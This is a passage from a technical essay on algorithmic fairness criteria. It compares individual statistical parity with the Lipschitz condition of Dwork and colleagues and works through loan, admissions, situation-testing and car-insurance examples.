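For the lender this is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35 again. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the lender can satisfy both criteria only if it approves high and low scorers at the same rate or the groups have equal shares of high scorers. The underlying rule is called weak transitivity. According to *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013), it always holds when all the variables are binary or when they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

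It can fail with three score levels. Suppose a lender follows a blind rule that approves 20% of low scorers, 50% of middle scorers and 80% of high scorers, and that the groups have these scores:

| Score | Approval rate in both groups | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Group 1's overall approval rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is 50%. Group 0's is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3, also 50%, so both criteria hold. But the groups have different mixes of scores, so S ⊥ X is false, and a high scorer is four times as likely to get a loan as a low scorer, so Ŷ ⊥ X is false too. Kamishima's statement is therefore not true in general.

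*A Note on the Relationship Between Conditional and Unconditional Independence* (2017) gives the condition that must be added to conditional independence to get ordinary independence. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this condition is that the cells' approval rates are uncorrelated with group 1's share of each cell, weighting each cell by its size. If the two groups in the table are equally large, group 1 makes up 57% of low scorers, 33% of middle scorers and 57% of high scorers. Its share falls and then rises while the approval rate climbs steadily, so the correlation is zero.

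Such rules exist for any two groups once there are at least three cells, because statistical parity then places only one linear equation on three or more approval rates, which is not enough to make them all equal. Two yes-or-no features already make four cells. Having many features therefore makes S ⊥ X unrealistic and also gives a designer more ways to balance the groups.

A rule that satisfies both criteria may still be unattractive. In the table, 70% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have at least a middle score, while 30% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have a high one. Each group is ahead at one of the two steps up the scale, and the approval rate rises by 30 points at both steps, so the advantages cancel. If group 1 were ahead at both steps, as group A is at the single step in the original loan example, every increase in the approval rate from one score to the next would widen the gap between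 the groups' approval rates. A rule could then satisfy both criteria only by approving everyone at the same rate or by favoring a lower score over a higher one somewhere. Kamishima's conclusion therefore holds for such populations if lenders never want a higher score to reduce an applicant's chance of approval.

The balance is also fragile. If a tenth of group 1 moved from low scores to high ones, the same rule would approve 56% of that group and statistical parity would fail. The lender in the table also needs a lottery, because a deterministic rule would have to approve or refuse everyone in a cell, and it could then give the groups equal approval rates only by approving everyone or no one.

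### Rank within one's own group

A designer can instead make S ⊥ X true by replacing each applicant's score with R, the applicant's percentile rank within their own group. A tenth of every group ranks in that group's top tenth, and the same holds at every other level, so R is independent of S. A rule that decides by R alone satisfies Ŷ ⊥ S | R, and because R is independent of S, it also satisfies Ŷ ⊥ S.

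Suppose the original lender ranks the applicants in each group by credit score, breaks ties by lot, and approves the top 585 of each 1,000. It still makes 1,170 loans, now divided equally between the groups. In group A, the loans all go to high scorers, 73% of whom get one. In group B, they go to all 300 high scorers and 41% of the low scorers. Applicants with the same rank receive the same decision, but applicants with the same credit score have very different chances of approval depending on their group. The lender also has to know each applicant's group to compute the rank R, so R is not a non-sensitive feature in Kamishima's sense. The two criteria are compatible here only because "like cases" now means people with the same rank within their own groups.

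The US Employment Service once used such a system. It tested job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery and in 1981 adopted a new percentile system for the results, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. An opinion column, *Rigging Test Scores By Race*, gives an example based on a Labor Department conversion table, in which a raw score of 300 is reported as 83 for a Black applicant, 67 for a Hispanic applicant and 45 for a white or Asian applicant. A committee of the National Academies concluded that referring candidates by rank within their groups was an effective way to balance productivity and racial equity, at least for the individual employer. But it declined to endorse the system as it stood, partly because of doubts about its legality. Congress then banned adjusting employment test scores by race in the Civil Rights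 Act of 1991.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, call the two ways of comparing people relative and absolute similarity. Relative similarity is based on a person's position within their own group, and absolute similarity on their position in the whole population. They show that the two unavoidably conflict when a designer wants statistical parity with the least loss of accuracy.

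A designer starts with a finished model that gives each person a number, such as a predicted college grade average. The designer may use group membership to adjust the numbers until men and women have the same distribution, while keeping the average squared change as small as possible. When the groups are equally large, the best adjustment gives the man and the woman at the same percentile of their own groups the average of their two predictions. Suppose the women's predictions average 3.4 and the men's 3.0, with the same spread around each average. The adjustment lowers every woman's prediction by 0.2 and raises every man's by 0.2. A woman and a man who both started at 3.2 end at 3.0 and 3.4, respectively.

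Xu and Strohmer prove that something like this always happens if the original predictions violate statistical parity and the adjustment covers every possible prediction in every group. The adjusted predictions then violate the condition of Dwork and colleagues, even if two people's results may differ by any fixed multiple of the distance between them, however large. Two people with the same original prediction are at distance zero, so they must receive the same result whatever the multiple. Individual statistical parity requires the same of a deterministic rule when X is the original prediction. Partial adjustments, which give up some parity for accuracy, also violate the condition of Dwork and colleagues, and adding the same random noise to the adjusted predictions of both groups doesn't prevent the violation.

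The three-level lender doesn't contradict this theorem, because Xu and Strohmer consider continuous predictions whose whole distributions must match, and they study only the most accurate adjustment. They deliberately exclude rules that achieve both kinds of fairness by discarding useful information.

They also prove that the best adjustment can meet a looser condition, which requires that people whose original predictions differ by less than ε receive adjusted predictions that differ by less than δ. This allows a man and a woman with the same original prediction to receive slightly different adjusted predictions. If no prediction moves by more than L, two people who started within ε of each other end within ε + 2L. The best adjustment therefore meets the looser condition whenever L is at most (δ − ε)/2. In the grade example, L is 0.2, so people who started within 0.1 of each other stay within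 0.5.

If the college set a limit of 0.3 instead, it could move each prediction only halfway. The gap between the averages would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the woman and man who both started at 3.2 would end at 3.1 and 3.3. Individual statistical parity given the original predictions would not permit even that adjustment, because it allows no difference between the two people's new predictions.

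## How the criterion relates to the pairwise condition of Dwork and colleagues

Xu and Strohmer's theorem is about the pairwise condition of Dwork and colleagues, but the adjusted grade predictions violate individual statistical parity as well. Both conditions formalize "treat like cases alike". Whether they are compatible depends on the similarity metric, and Dwork and colleagues allow metrics for which they conflict, contrary to Kamishima's argument that the two are compatible in general.

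### The condition and its two distances

Dwork and colleagues consider a rule M that assigns each person u a probability distribution M(u) over the possible outcomes. The rule satisfies the pairwise condition if, for every two people u and v,

D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v).

The similarity metric d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how differently the rule treats them. The pairwise condition is a Lipschitz condition. It sets only an upper limit on D, so a rule may treat very different people the same way.

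The simplest choice for D is total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is

D<sub>tv</sub>(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over every outcome a. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For a yes-or-no decision, it is just the difference between the two chances of a yes. If a lender approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the distance is ½(0.7 + 0.7), or 0.7.

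Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants from the same high school have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric leaves out family wealth, so the distance between the applicants is only 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance. These chances differ by 0.2, which is twenty times what the condition allows.

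Because total variation distance never exceeds 1, the metric needs a matching scale, with distances near 0 for very similar people and near 1 for very different people. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is stricter about rare outcomes. Chances of 1% and 2% differ by 0.01 in total variation, but by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on the ratio-based measure.

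Many rules can satisfy the condition for a given metric, and treating everyone identically always does. To choose among them, an organization assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, and a computer finds the permitted rule with the lowest expected loss. Two advertisers could therefore use the same metric of creditworthiness, one to reach people with good credit and the other to reach people with poor credit.

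### Who supplies the similarity metric

Dwork and colleagues wrote that the metric should ideally express the truth about which people are similar for a task, but they expected it to be society's best current approximation in practice. They imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They did not trust the organization that wants the decisions made, such as a credit card company, so they had a separate party that holds the data classify people. The organization could influence the result only by stating its costs.

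Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They pointed out that lenders already use credit scores and colleges combine grades with test scores. They thought that machine learning could help estimate the distance between two members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups might need human insight. A panel of experts could judge particular pairs, but experts are expensive, and Dwork and colleagues left open how many pairs the panel would have to judge.

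Later authors doubt that either source is reliable. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that a metric learned from data makes the fairness of one algorithm depend on a second algorithm, whose own fairness then needs checking. Equally accurate models may also imply very different metrics. Fleisher warns that human judges may share the same biases, in which case consulting more of them won't cancel the errors. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that the pairwise condition shifts responsibility for fairness from the predictor to the metric, which makes it unsuitable where no reliable, non-discriminating metric is available. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) still describes the distances as user-specified and says that people have to define similarity for each context.

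Individual statistical parity doesn't need a metric. Someone has to decide which features X contains, but after that two people either have the same features or they don't. If the criterion were equivalent to the pairwise condition, designers could avoid choosing a metric, which is the hardest part of Dwork and colleagues' proposal.

### Kamishima's argument for compatibility

Kamishima restates the pairwise condition before comparing the two. Here, M maps a person's non-sensitive features x to a point in a "fair" feature space, and an ordinary predictor takes that point as input. The condition requires people who are close in the original space to be at least as close in the fair one.

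Kamishima states that the distance measure of Dwork and colleagues does not use sensitive information, and that the fair space contains none. Predictions made from that space therefore do not use the sensitive attribute, as fairness through unawareness requires. Because unawareness and individual statistical parity share a formula, Kamishima concludes that the two formalizations are compatible. Kamishima's 2023 slides present the same argument, going from Dwork and colleagues' condition to unawareness and then to the new criterion.

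This argument depends largely on the restatement, in which M takes only x as input. Every such M is blind and satisfies individual parity, even if it violates the pairwise condition. In the original version, M takes a person as input, so the person's group may affect the result, depending on the metric and the loss function that the organization specifies.

The word "compatible" also leaves open how closely the conditions agree. It could mean only that some rule satisfies both conditions, which is always true because a rule that gives everyone the same chance does. For individual parity to replace the pairwise condition, the two would have to permit the same rules.

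### Metrics that ignore the sensitive attribute

Describe each person by features x and group s, and suppose that the metric depends only on x. Two people with the same features are then at distance 0, even if they belong to different groups. The definition allows this, since Dwork and colleagues require only that distances are symmetric and never negative, and that each person is at distance 0 from themselves. The pairwise condition gives

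D(M(x, s), M(x, s′)) ≤ d((x, s), (x, s′)) = 0,

so M(x, s) and M(x, s′) are the same distribution. This is individual statistical parity at x. For metrics of this kind, Kamishima is right that the pairwise condition leads to individual parity, and the proof doesn't need to mention blindness.

A rule can satisfy individual parity and still violate the pairwise condition. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with a credit score of 700 or more. The rule ignores group membership, so it satisfies individual parity. Now let the distance between two applicants be 0.005 for each point between their scores, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with scores of 699 and 700 are at distance 0.005, so the pairwise condition allows their probabilities of approval to differ by at most 0.005. Under the lender's rule they differ by 1, since the first applicant is certain to be rejected and the second is certain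 to be approved. Individual parity allows this difference because it only compares applicants with the same features.

With this metric, the lender could satisfy the pairwise condition by letting the chance of approval rise by half a percentage point for each point of credit score, from 0% at 600 to 100% at 800. An applicant with 699 would then have a 49.5% chance and an applicant with 700 a 50% chance. The lender would have to draw lots for everyone with a score between 600 and 800. Some people will see this as a defect of the pairwise condition. Fleisher cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a distance-based version of the like-cases maxim forbids sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age.

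Thresholds also affect the two conditions differently. If the lender stops drawing lots and approves everyone whose chance is at least 50%, the cutoff is again 700. The decisions then violate the pairwise condition, although the probabilities satisfied it. Räz (2023) also notes this possibility in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. Individual parity still holds, as it does whenever the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. Dwork and colleagues prove that processing an outcome after the draw preserves their condition, but their result does not cover replacing the draw with a threshold.

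For one particular metric, the two conditions do coincide. Let

d(u, v) = 0 if u and v have the same x, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the distance between two people is 0 if they have the same features and 1 otherwise. The pairwise condition then requires identical probabilities for people with the same features. It places no limit on how much probabilities differ between people with different features, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. For any rule whose probabilities depend only on x and s, this condition is exactly individual statistical parity. Räz calls this distance the discrete metric and criticizes it as almost empty when the features are detailed enough to tell everyone apart.

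The match is less exact if decisions also depend on something that nobody recorded. Suppose a loan officer approves all applicants who have a firm handshake and rejects the rest, and half of each group has one at every credit score. Individual parity holds because both groups have a 50% approval rate at every score, but the pairwise condition with the same 0-or-1 metric fails because two applicants with identical records can have approval chances of 100% and 0%.

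Ritov and colleagues had already compared the two approaches in 2017, observing that both treat similar people similarly but define similarity differently. Dwork and colleagues do not separate protected attributes from the rest, but a designer can build that separation into the metric, as the 0-or-1 metric does. A metric can also express the approximate parity that Ritov and colleagues propose. If people with the same features but in different groups are at distance ε instead of 0, the rule may treat them differently by up to ε.

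A smaller distance makes the pairwise condition stricter, and distances above 1 have the same effect as a distance of 1. So among metrics that ignore the sensitive attribute, the 0-or-1 metric gives the weakest condition. With any other such metric, the condition still requires individual parity and may also limit how differently a rule treats people whose features are close but not identical.

### How far apart the groups can be

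Because of this connection, a theorem of Dwork and colleagues can be applied to individual parity. It shows that when a rule satisfies the pairwise condition, the largest possible gap between two groups' acceptance rates depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution of features to match the other group's.

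Matching people in pairs is one way to prove that the pairwise condition limits the gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each member of A is matched with a different member of B. The gap then equals the average difference in approval probability across the pairs. Under the pairwise condition, the difference within a pair is no larger than the distance between its members, so the gap can't exceed the average distance. This is true for any matching, and the matching with the smallest average distance gives the lowest limit, which is the earthmover distance. If the groups differ in size, the analyst can match shares of each group instead of individual people.

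Dwork and colleagues mention this argument but prove the theorem using linear programming. Their proof also shows that the limit is exact. Some permitted rule produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance whenever distances never exceed 1 and satisfy the triangle inequality (going through a third person is never a shortcut).

In the loan example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B have high credit scores. With the 0-or-1 metric, the best matching pairs as many people as possible with someone who has the same score. It can pair 30% of each group as high scorers and 20% as low scorers. The remaining half of group A has high scores and the remaining half of group B has low ones, so these pairs are at distance 1. The average distance is 0.5, which is also the total variation distance between the groups' features:

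½(|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5.

Any rule that satisfies individual parity in this population therefore produces a gap of at most 50 percentage points. The lender's gap is 35 points, and it would reach 50 if the lender approved every high scorer and no low scorers.

The lender's actual rule also satisfies a stricter version of the pairwise condition. It approves high scorers with probability 0.9 and low scorers with probability 0.2, so it meets the condition if the distance between a high scorer and a low scorer is set at 0.7. With that metric, the earthmover distance falls to 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, which equals the gap that the lender produces.

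The same calculation applies to the six largest Berkeley departments. Departments A and B received 51% of the men's applications and 7% of the women's, while each of the other four received a larger share of the women's. The total variation distance is about 0.44. If the university had admitted everyone who applied to A or B and nobody else, men and women would have had equal admission rates within every department, but the overall gap would have been about 44 points, the largest possible under equal departmental rates. The actual gap was about 14 points.

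An auditor can use the limit as a test. If the lender's approval rates differed by 60 points, the auditor could conclude, without seeing any decisions broken down by score, that the lender was treating some applicants with the same score differently. A gap below the limit doesn't show whether the lender is doing this, because unequal treatment within cells can also produce small gaps.

The limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates can be much higher under individual parity than under a metric with degrees of similarity. Suppose every member of group A has an even credit score, and each has a counterpart in group B who scores one point less. No one in group A has the same score as anyone in group B, so the total variation distance is 1, and a lender can satisfy individual parity while approving all of group A and none of group B. Under a metric that sets a distance of 0.005 per point,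 the earthmover distance is also 0.005, and the approval rates can differ by at most half a percentage point.

### Metrics that use the sensitive attribute

Kamishima assumes that the metric used by Dwork and colleagues excludes sensitive information, but they do not make that assumption. They call their approach "fairness through awareness" and explain that the awareness comes from the metric. Fleisher also stresses that the condition does not require the metric to exclude membership in protected groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) makes this explicit in its notation by defining the distance on features and the sensitive attribute together.

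Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the most talented minority students study engineering and the most talented majority students study finance. They present it partly as a criticism of blindness, and attribute an employer's poor choice of minority candidates to ignoring group membership.

Suppose the employer's records contain only field of study and group, and the metric measures talent. Minority engineers and majority finance students are both highly talented, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between minority finance students and majority engineers is also 0. The pairwise condition requires equal chances within each of these pairs, while individual parity requires equal chances among all engineers and among all finance students. A rule that satisfies both has to give all four kinds of student the same chance, so the employer can't use the records to find talented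 people.

The conflict also arises when a college adjusts test scores. Dwork and colleagues allow a designer to "adjust" a metric or make one up, and they note that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. They connect this with one philosophy behind affirmative action, the view that the original metric misses potential left undeveloped because of unequal access to resources. In Fleisher's version, an appropriate metric treats a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

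Suppose a college treats a score of 1500 in group A as equivalent to 1600 in group B, because applicants in group A have had less preparation. It adds 100 points to every score in group A and measures the distance between two applicants by their adjusted scores, again at 0.005 per point up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the largest difference in admission chances that each condition permits for three pairs of applicants.

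| Applicants | Adjusted scores | Pairwise condition | Individual parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 in group A, 1600 in group B | 1600 and 1600 | 0 points | No limit |
| 1500 in group A, 1500 in group B | 1600 and 1500 | 50 points | 0 points |
| 1500 in group B, 1600 in group B | 1500 and 1600 | 50 points | No limit |

A college could satisfy the pairwise condition by letting the chance of admission rise steadily from 0% at an adjusted score of 1400 to 100% at 1600. An applicant with an original score of 1500 would then have a 100% chance of admission in group A and a 50% chance in group B. This violates individual parity if X includes the original score.

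If the college imposes both conditions, it must give an applicant with 1500 in group A the same chance as an applicant with 1600 in group B, because of the pairwise condition, and the same chance as an applicant with 1500 in group B, because of individual parity. It must therefore give members of group B with scores of 1500 and 1600 the same chance, which neither condition alone requires. The same reasoning links 1400 to 1500, 1300 to 1400, and so on down the scale, as long as both groups have applicants at each score. If a higher score must also never reduce an applicant's chance, the college has to give every applicant the same chance.

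Kamishima's compatibility claim therefore does not extend to metrics that use the sensitive attribute. The claim would be correct if every acceptable metric ignored that attribute, but whether metrics should do so is a moral question that Dwork and colleagues leave open. Fleisher criticizes a different method, which requires a prediction to stay the same when a person's sensitive attribute changes, for giving up the benefits of awareness. That method cannot count corrective measures such as affirmative action as fair. Individual parity has the same limitation when the features X include unadjusted scores.

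The freedom to use the sensitive attribute also carries a risk. Fleisher imagines a university that trains an algorithm on past decisions favoring white applicants. The algorithm predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. Under a metric that counts race as a relevant difference, the algorithm could satisfy the pairwise condition. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* gives a similar warning about metrics that use protected attributes. Individual parity rules out the algorithm if it treats applicants with the same record differently by race, whatever metric the university chooses.

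Eva describes the choice of metric as a dilemma. If the metric includes protected attributes, it seems to allow different predictions for people who differ only in race, which the condition was supposed to prevent. If the metric leaves them out, the designer still has to decide how to handle features strongly correlated with them. Individual parity settles only whether to include protected attributes.

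### "Fair affirmative action"

The pairwise condition can leave a large gap between groups, and Dwork and colleagues wanted a way to close it. Adding statistical parity may not work. In their example of two clusters of borrowers, they suppose for simplicity that the lower cluster contains the entire minority, a tenth of the population, and an equal number of people from the majority. Statistical parity requires the minority to see the better loan offer as often as the majority does. Most of the majority is in the upper cluster, so the lender must treat the minority much like that cluster. The pairwise condition then requires the lender to treat the majority's members in the lower cluster the same way, so the only rules that satisfy both conditions ignore the difference between the clusters.

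Their alternative, which they call "fair affirmative action", keeps statistical parity and keeps the pairwise condition within each group, but relaxes it between groups. The method first matches each member of the minority to one or more members of the majority, with a probability for each match. Together these matches must cover the majority evenly, and similar members of the minority must have similar matches. Among the matchings that meet these requirements, the method picks the one with the smallest average distance. It then finds the best rule for the majority alone, subject to the pairwise condition. To decide about a member of the minority, it draws one of that person's matches and applies the rule as it would to that match.

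When choosing the majority's rule, the organization normally also counts the losses from the resulting decisions about the minority. Dwork and colleagues allow a version that leaves those losses out, so the organization has no say in how the rule treats the minority. This might suit an organization that knows little about the minority, or one with a special legal status because of past discrimination against the minority.

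In the loan example, group B takes the place of the minority. Let the distance between high and low scorers be 0.7, whatever their group, and suppose the lender keeps its approval rates for group A at 90% and 20%. The cheapest matching pairs all 300 high scorers in group B with high scorers in group A. Of the 700 low scorers in group B, it matches the equivalent of 500 with high scorers and 200 with low scorers. A low scorer in group B therefore has a 5/7 chance of being treated like a high scorer in group A, and the approval probability is

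5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.7.

High scorers in group B keep their 90% chance of approval. The lender now approves 76% of each group, so statistical parity holds. The pairwise condition holds within each group, since the approval chances of high and low scorers differ by 70 points in group A and 20 points in group B. Both the pairwise condition and individual parity fail between groups, because low scorers have a 70% chance in group B and only a 20% chance in group A.

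Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on how much the method can violate the condition between groups. A minority member's violation is the largest amount by which their difference in treatment from any majority member exceeds the distance between the two. The average violation across the minority is at most the average distance in the matching. In the example, the violation is 0.5 for the 70% of group B with low scores and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.35. The average distance in the matching is also 0.35, so here the average violation is as large as the theorem allows.

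The matching also protects against a lender that deliberately picks the wrong members of group B. If the method dropped the pairwise condition between groups without matching their members, the lender could approve 150 of group B's 300 high scorers and 610 of its 700 low scorers. It would still approve 76% of the group, and high and low scorers' chances of approval would differ by 37 points, within the permitted 70. Minimizing the distance between matches prevents this by matching group B's high scorers with group A's. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to protected groups that overlap.

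Dwork and colleagues also suggest replacing the metric with one that stays as close as possible to the original but makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. The pairwise condition then keeps the groups' acceptance rates close together. In an extreme case, the distance between two people is the difference between their percentile ranks within their own groups. Every group has the same distribution of ranks, so the earthmover distance is zero, and every rule that satisfies the pairwise condition also satisfies statistical parity.

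## What to do when no two people have the same features

The bank's records of education, income and marital status divide its 8,000 past applicants into only 24 cells, with an average of 333 people in each. Most real records are more detailed, which leaves fewer people in each cell to compare.

### Cells with one person

Suppose the bank records ten features with four possible values each, which gives 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, cells. If its 6,000 experienced and 2,000 young applicants were equally likely to fall into any cell, only about 11 pairs of one experienced and one young applicant would share a cell. Somewhat more real applicants would match, because people with high incomes, for example, also tend to have savings. But every added feature splits the cells again, and a continuous feature, such as income to the nearest cent, leaves almost no exact matches.

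The criterion holds automatically in any cell with only one group, including a cell with one person. If no young applicant has the same file as an experienced one, the bank could refuse every young applicant, approve every experienced one, and still satisfy individual statistical parity.

The criterion looks less trivial if it applies to the wider population from which applicants come. If that population contains both young and experienced people with every possible file, the bank's policy clearly violates the criterion. But nobody could prove this from the bank's records, because no two applicants in them have the same file.

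Räz states the problem as a theorem about the pairwise condition with the 0-or-1 metric, which matches individual statistical parity for rules that depend only on recorded data. A set of features has "unique identifiers" if no two people have the same values, as with complete DNA sequences, pictures of faces or fingerprints. With such features, no two people count as alike, so every possible rule satisfies the condition, and each person has something that can justify treating them differently from everyone else. Other metrics have the same weakness if they give enough weight to the characteristics that set people apart.

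One possible remedy is to group applicants by their probability of repaying instead of their features. Under what Räz calls absolute individual fairness, two applicants with the same probability must have the same distribution of predictions, even if their features differ. This would make the groups larger if many applicants had exactly the same probability. Räz argues, using a theorem from statistics, that detailed features usually produce equally detailed probabilities, so most applicants would still be alone in their group. The bank would also have to know these probabilities, which it can only estimate.

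### Comparing people who are nearly alike

Kamishima acknowledges that exact matching suits categories better than continuous features, where people with slightly different values should sometimes count as alike. The 2023 paper suggests a "soft" version of conditioning, in which parity holds with high probability in the neighborhood of a person's features x. It doesn't develop the idea, but one way to do so is to choose a distance between sets of features and a radius h, and compare the two groups among everyone within h of x. The local gap is

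When no two people have the same features, we can compare the two groups' rates of positive predictions among people whose features are close to x. The gap at x is then G<sub>h</sub>(x) = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, X within h of x) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, X within h of x)|, where Ŷ is the prediction, S is the group, X is a person's features, and h is the largest distance from x at which we still include someone.

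A rule could pass if this gap is at most some tolerance ε for, say, 95% of applicants.

The choice of h determines how far the criterion moves from individuals toward groups. With h = 0, the comparison covers only people with exactly the same features, and a tolerance of zero for every applicant gives individual statistical parity. If h is so large that every neighborhood includes the whole population, every local gap equals the overall gap between the groups, and the test becomes statistical parity.

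For any h above zero, a blind rule can fail. If the lender approves everyone with a credit score of 700 or more, and h is 10 points, the neighborhood of 700 runs from 690 to 710. If 70% of group A's members in this range score at least 700, but only 40% of group B's do, the local gap is 30 percentage points. The gap arises because the groups have different mixes of scores within the neighborhood, even though the lender treats everyone with the same score alike. Around a score of 650, the gap is zero because the lender refuses everyone in that range.

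Blind rules without jumps do better. Let p(x) be the chance of approval for someone with features x, and suppose it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Everyone in the neighborhood is within h of x, so their chances all lie between p(x) − hL and p(x) + hL. Each group's approval rate is an average of such chances and lies in the same range, so

G<sub>h</sub>(x) ≤ 2hL.

Suppose a lender approves applicants by lottery, and each extra point of credit score raises an applicant's chance of approval by half a percentage point. Then L = 0.005, and with h = 10, the lender's local gap can't exceed 10 percentage points.

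An auditor can use the same reasoning to detect unequal treatment. Suppose the rule may use the applicant's group, but within each group the chance of approval changes by at most L per unit of distance. If two people with features x, one from each group, have chances of approval that differ by g, the local gap is at most g + 2hL. An auditor who finds a gap of 25 points where 2hL is 10 points can conclude that g is at least 15 points, because differences in credit score can explain at most 10 points of the gap.

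To make this inference about people with slightly different features, an auditor needs a distance between people and a limit on how fast the rule may change. The pairwise condition uses these same two things, which individual statistical parity seemed to make unnecessary.

A limit on slope also permits some odd rules. Räz describes a "folding" of scores that reverses the order of people in a chosen range without increasing the distance between any two scores. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.5, someone at 0.4 stays there, someone at 0.5 drops to 0.3, and everyone above 0.5 loses 0.2. Someone who wanted to harm a group could fold a range where that group is overrepresented.

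Many features also make it hard to keep neighborhoods small. Suppose 8,000 applicants are spread evenly over ten continuous features, and an auditor wants about 100 people, or 1.25% of the total, in each neighborhood. A box containing 1.25% of a ten-dimensional space covers about 65% of the range of every feature (0.65^10 ≈ 0.013), so people in the same neighborhood would hardly be alike.

### Situation testing

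An auditor can also fix the number of people in each comparison and let the radius vary. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) did this in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, which automates situation testing, a legal method that compares similar people who differ in a sensitive attribute. For each member of a protected group, their method finds the k most similar people within that group and the k most similar people outside it. If the two sets were treated significantly differently, it labels the person as discriminated against. The researchers used these labels to train a model that describes who suffers discrimination. They also changed the decisions that labeled people had received, then trained a new classifier on the changed data.

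*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses the same distance as the 2011 method. For a category such as marital status, two people are at distance 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as salary, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the feature's range. The overall distance is the average across all features except the sensitive attribute. Kamishima regards situation testing as a kind of individual fairness, provided the law allows decisions to use every non-sensitive feature.

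Choosing k guarantees that there is always someone to compare, but where people are scarce the nearest neighbors may be far away. Alvarez and Ruggieri ran a simulation that reveals what this does to the results. They generated 5,000 loan applicants, including 1,712 women, whose salaries and account balances were lower than they would have been for men. An imaginary bank approved everyone whose annual salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. The bank never used gender, so its decisions satisfied individual statistical parity exactly. Situation testing flagged some of the women anyway:

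| Neighbors in each set (k) | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 55 | 65 | 84 | 107 | 204 |
| Flagged with statistical significance | 44 | 57 | 65 | 85 | 148 |

All of these flags are false alarms about individual statistical parity, and they have the same cause as the local gap around a credit score of 700. For the 55 women flagged at k = 15, the bank had rejected on average 59% of the female neighbors and 15% of the male ones. The female neighbors had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which the bank's formula converts to about $224,800, just below the cutoff. The male neighbors averaged $96,182 and $26,347, which converts to about $227,900, just above it. As k grows, the test compares each woman with less similar people and flags more women. Significance tests don't solve the problem, because they only rule out chance, and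 the neighbors' salaries do differ.

Alvarez and Ruggieri think ordinary situation testing finds too few cases. They want to detect indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. They object to comparing women with men on the same salary when gender has affected the salary. Their method uses a causal model to estimate what a woman's features would have been if she were a man. In one example, a rejected woman has a salary of $35,000, and the model estimates that her male counterpart would have a salary of $50,796 and about twice her account balance. The method then compares women similar to her with men similar to this estimated counterpart. It flags 288 women at k = 15 and 534 at k = 250.

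This tests a different criterion, since it deliberately compares people with different features. Its results also depend on the causal model, which Alvarez and Ruggieri accept can only reflect an agreed view of the problem because there is no true model to check it against. Lenders and Calders kept closer to the original method. According to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024), they developed an algorithm that learns from data how much weight each feature should have in the distance.

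### A test on car insurance premiums

Some statistical methods test conditional independence across a whole dataset without dividing it into cells. Ritov and colleagues used one to examine the charge that American insurers overcharge drivers in minority neighborhoods. The insurers reply that drivers there have more accidents, so the researchers tested whether premiums were independent of an area's minority population given its accident costs.

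The data consisted of 98,441 quotes gathered for a ProPublica investigation, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry 13,000 miles a year. Only her zip code changes. The measure of risk was the amount that insurers paid out in liability claims in each zip code, divided by the number of insured cars.

The test relies on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. With suitable kernels, a statistician can define a generalized covariance Σ that detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. Writing Ŷ for the quote, S for the minority share and X for the risk, the quantity of interest is

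Σ<sub>ŶS|X</sub> = Σ<sub>ŶS</sub> − Σ<sub>ŶX</sub> Σ<sub>XX</sub><sup>−1</sup> Σ<sub>XS</sub>.

The first term measures how quotes vary with minority share, and the second subtracts the part of that variation explained by risk. The full test uses the pair (Ŷ, X) instead of Ŷ alone, so that overcharging at one level of risk cannot cancel undercharging at another. Under some technical conditions, the result is zero exactly when quotes are independent of minority share given risk (Ŷ ⊥ S | X). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if this independence held.

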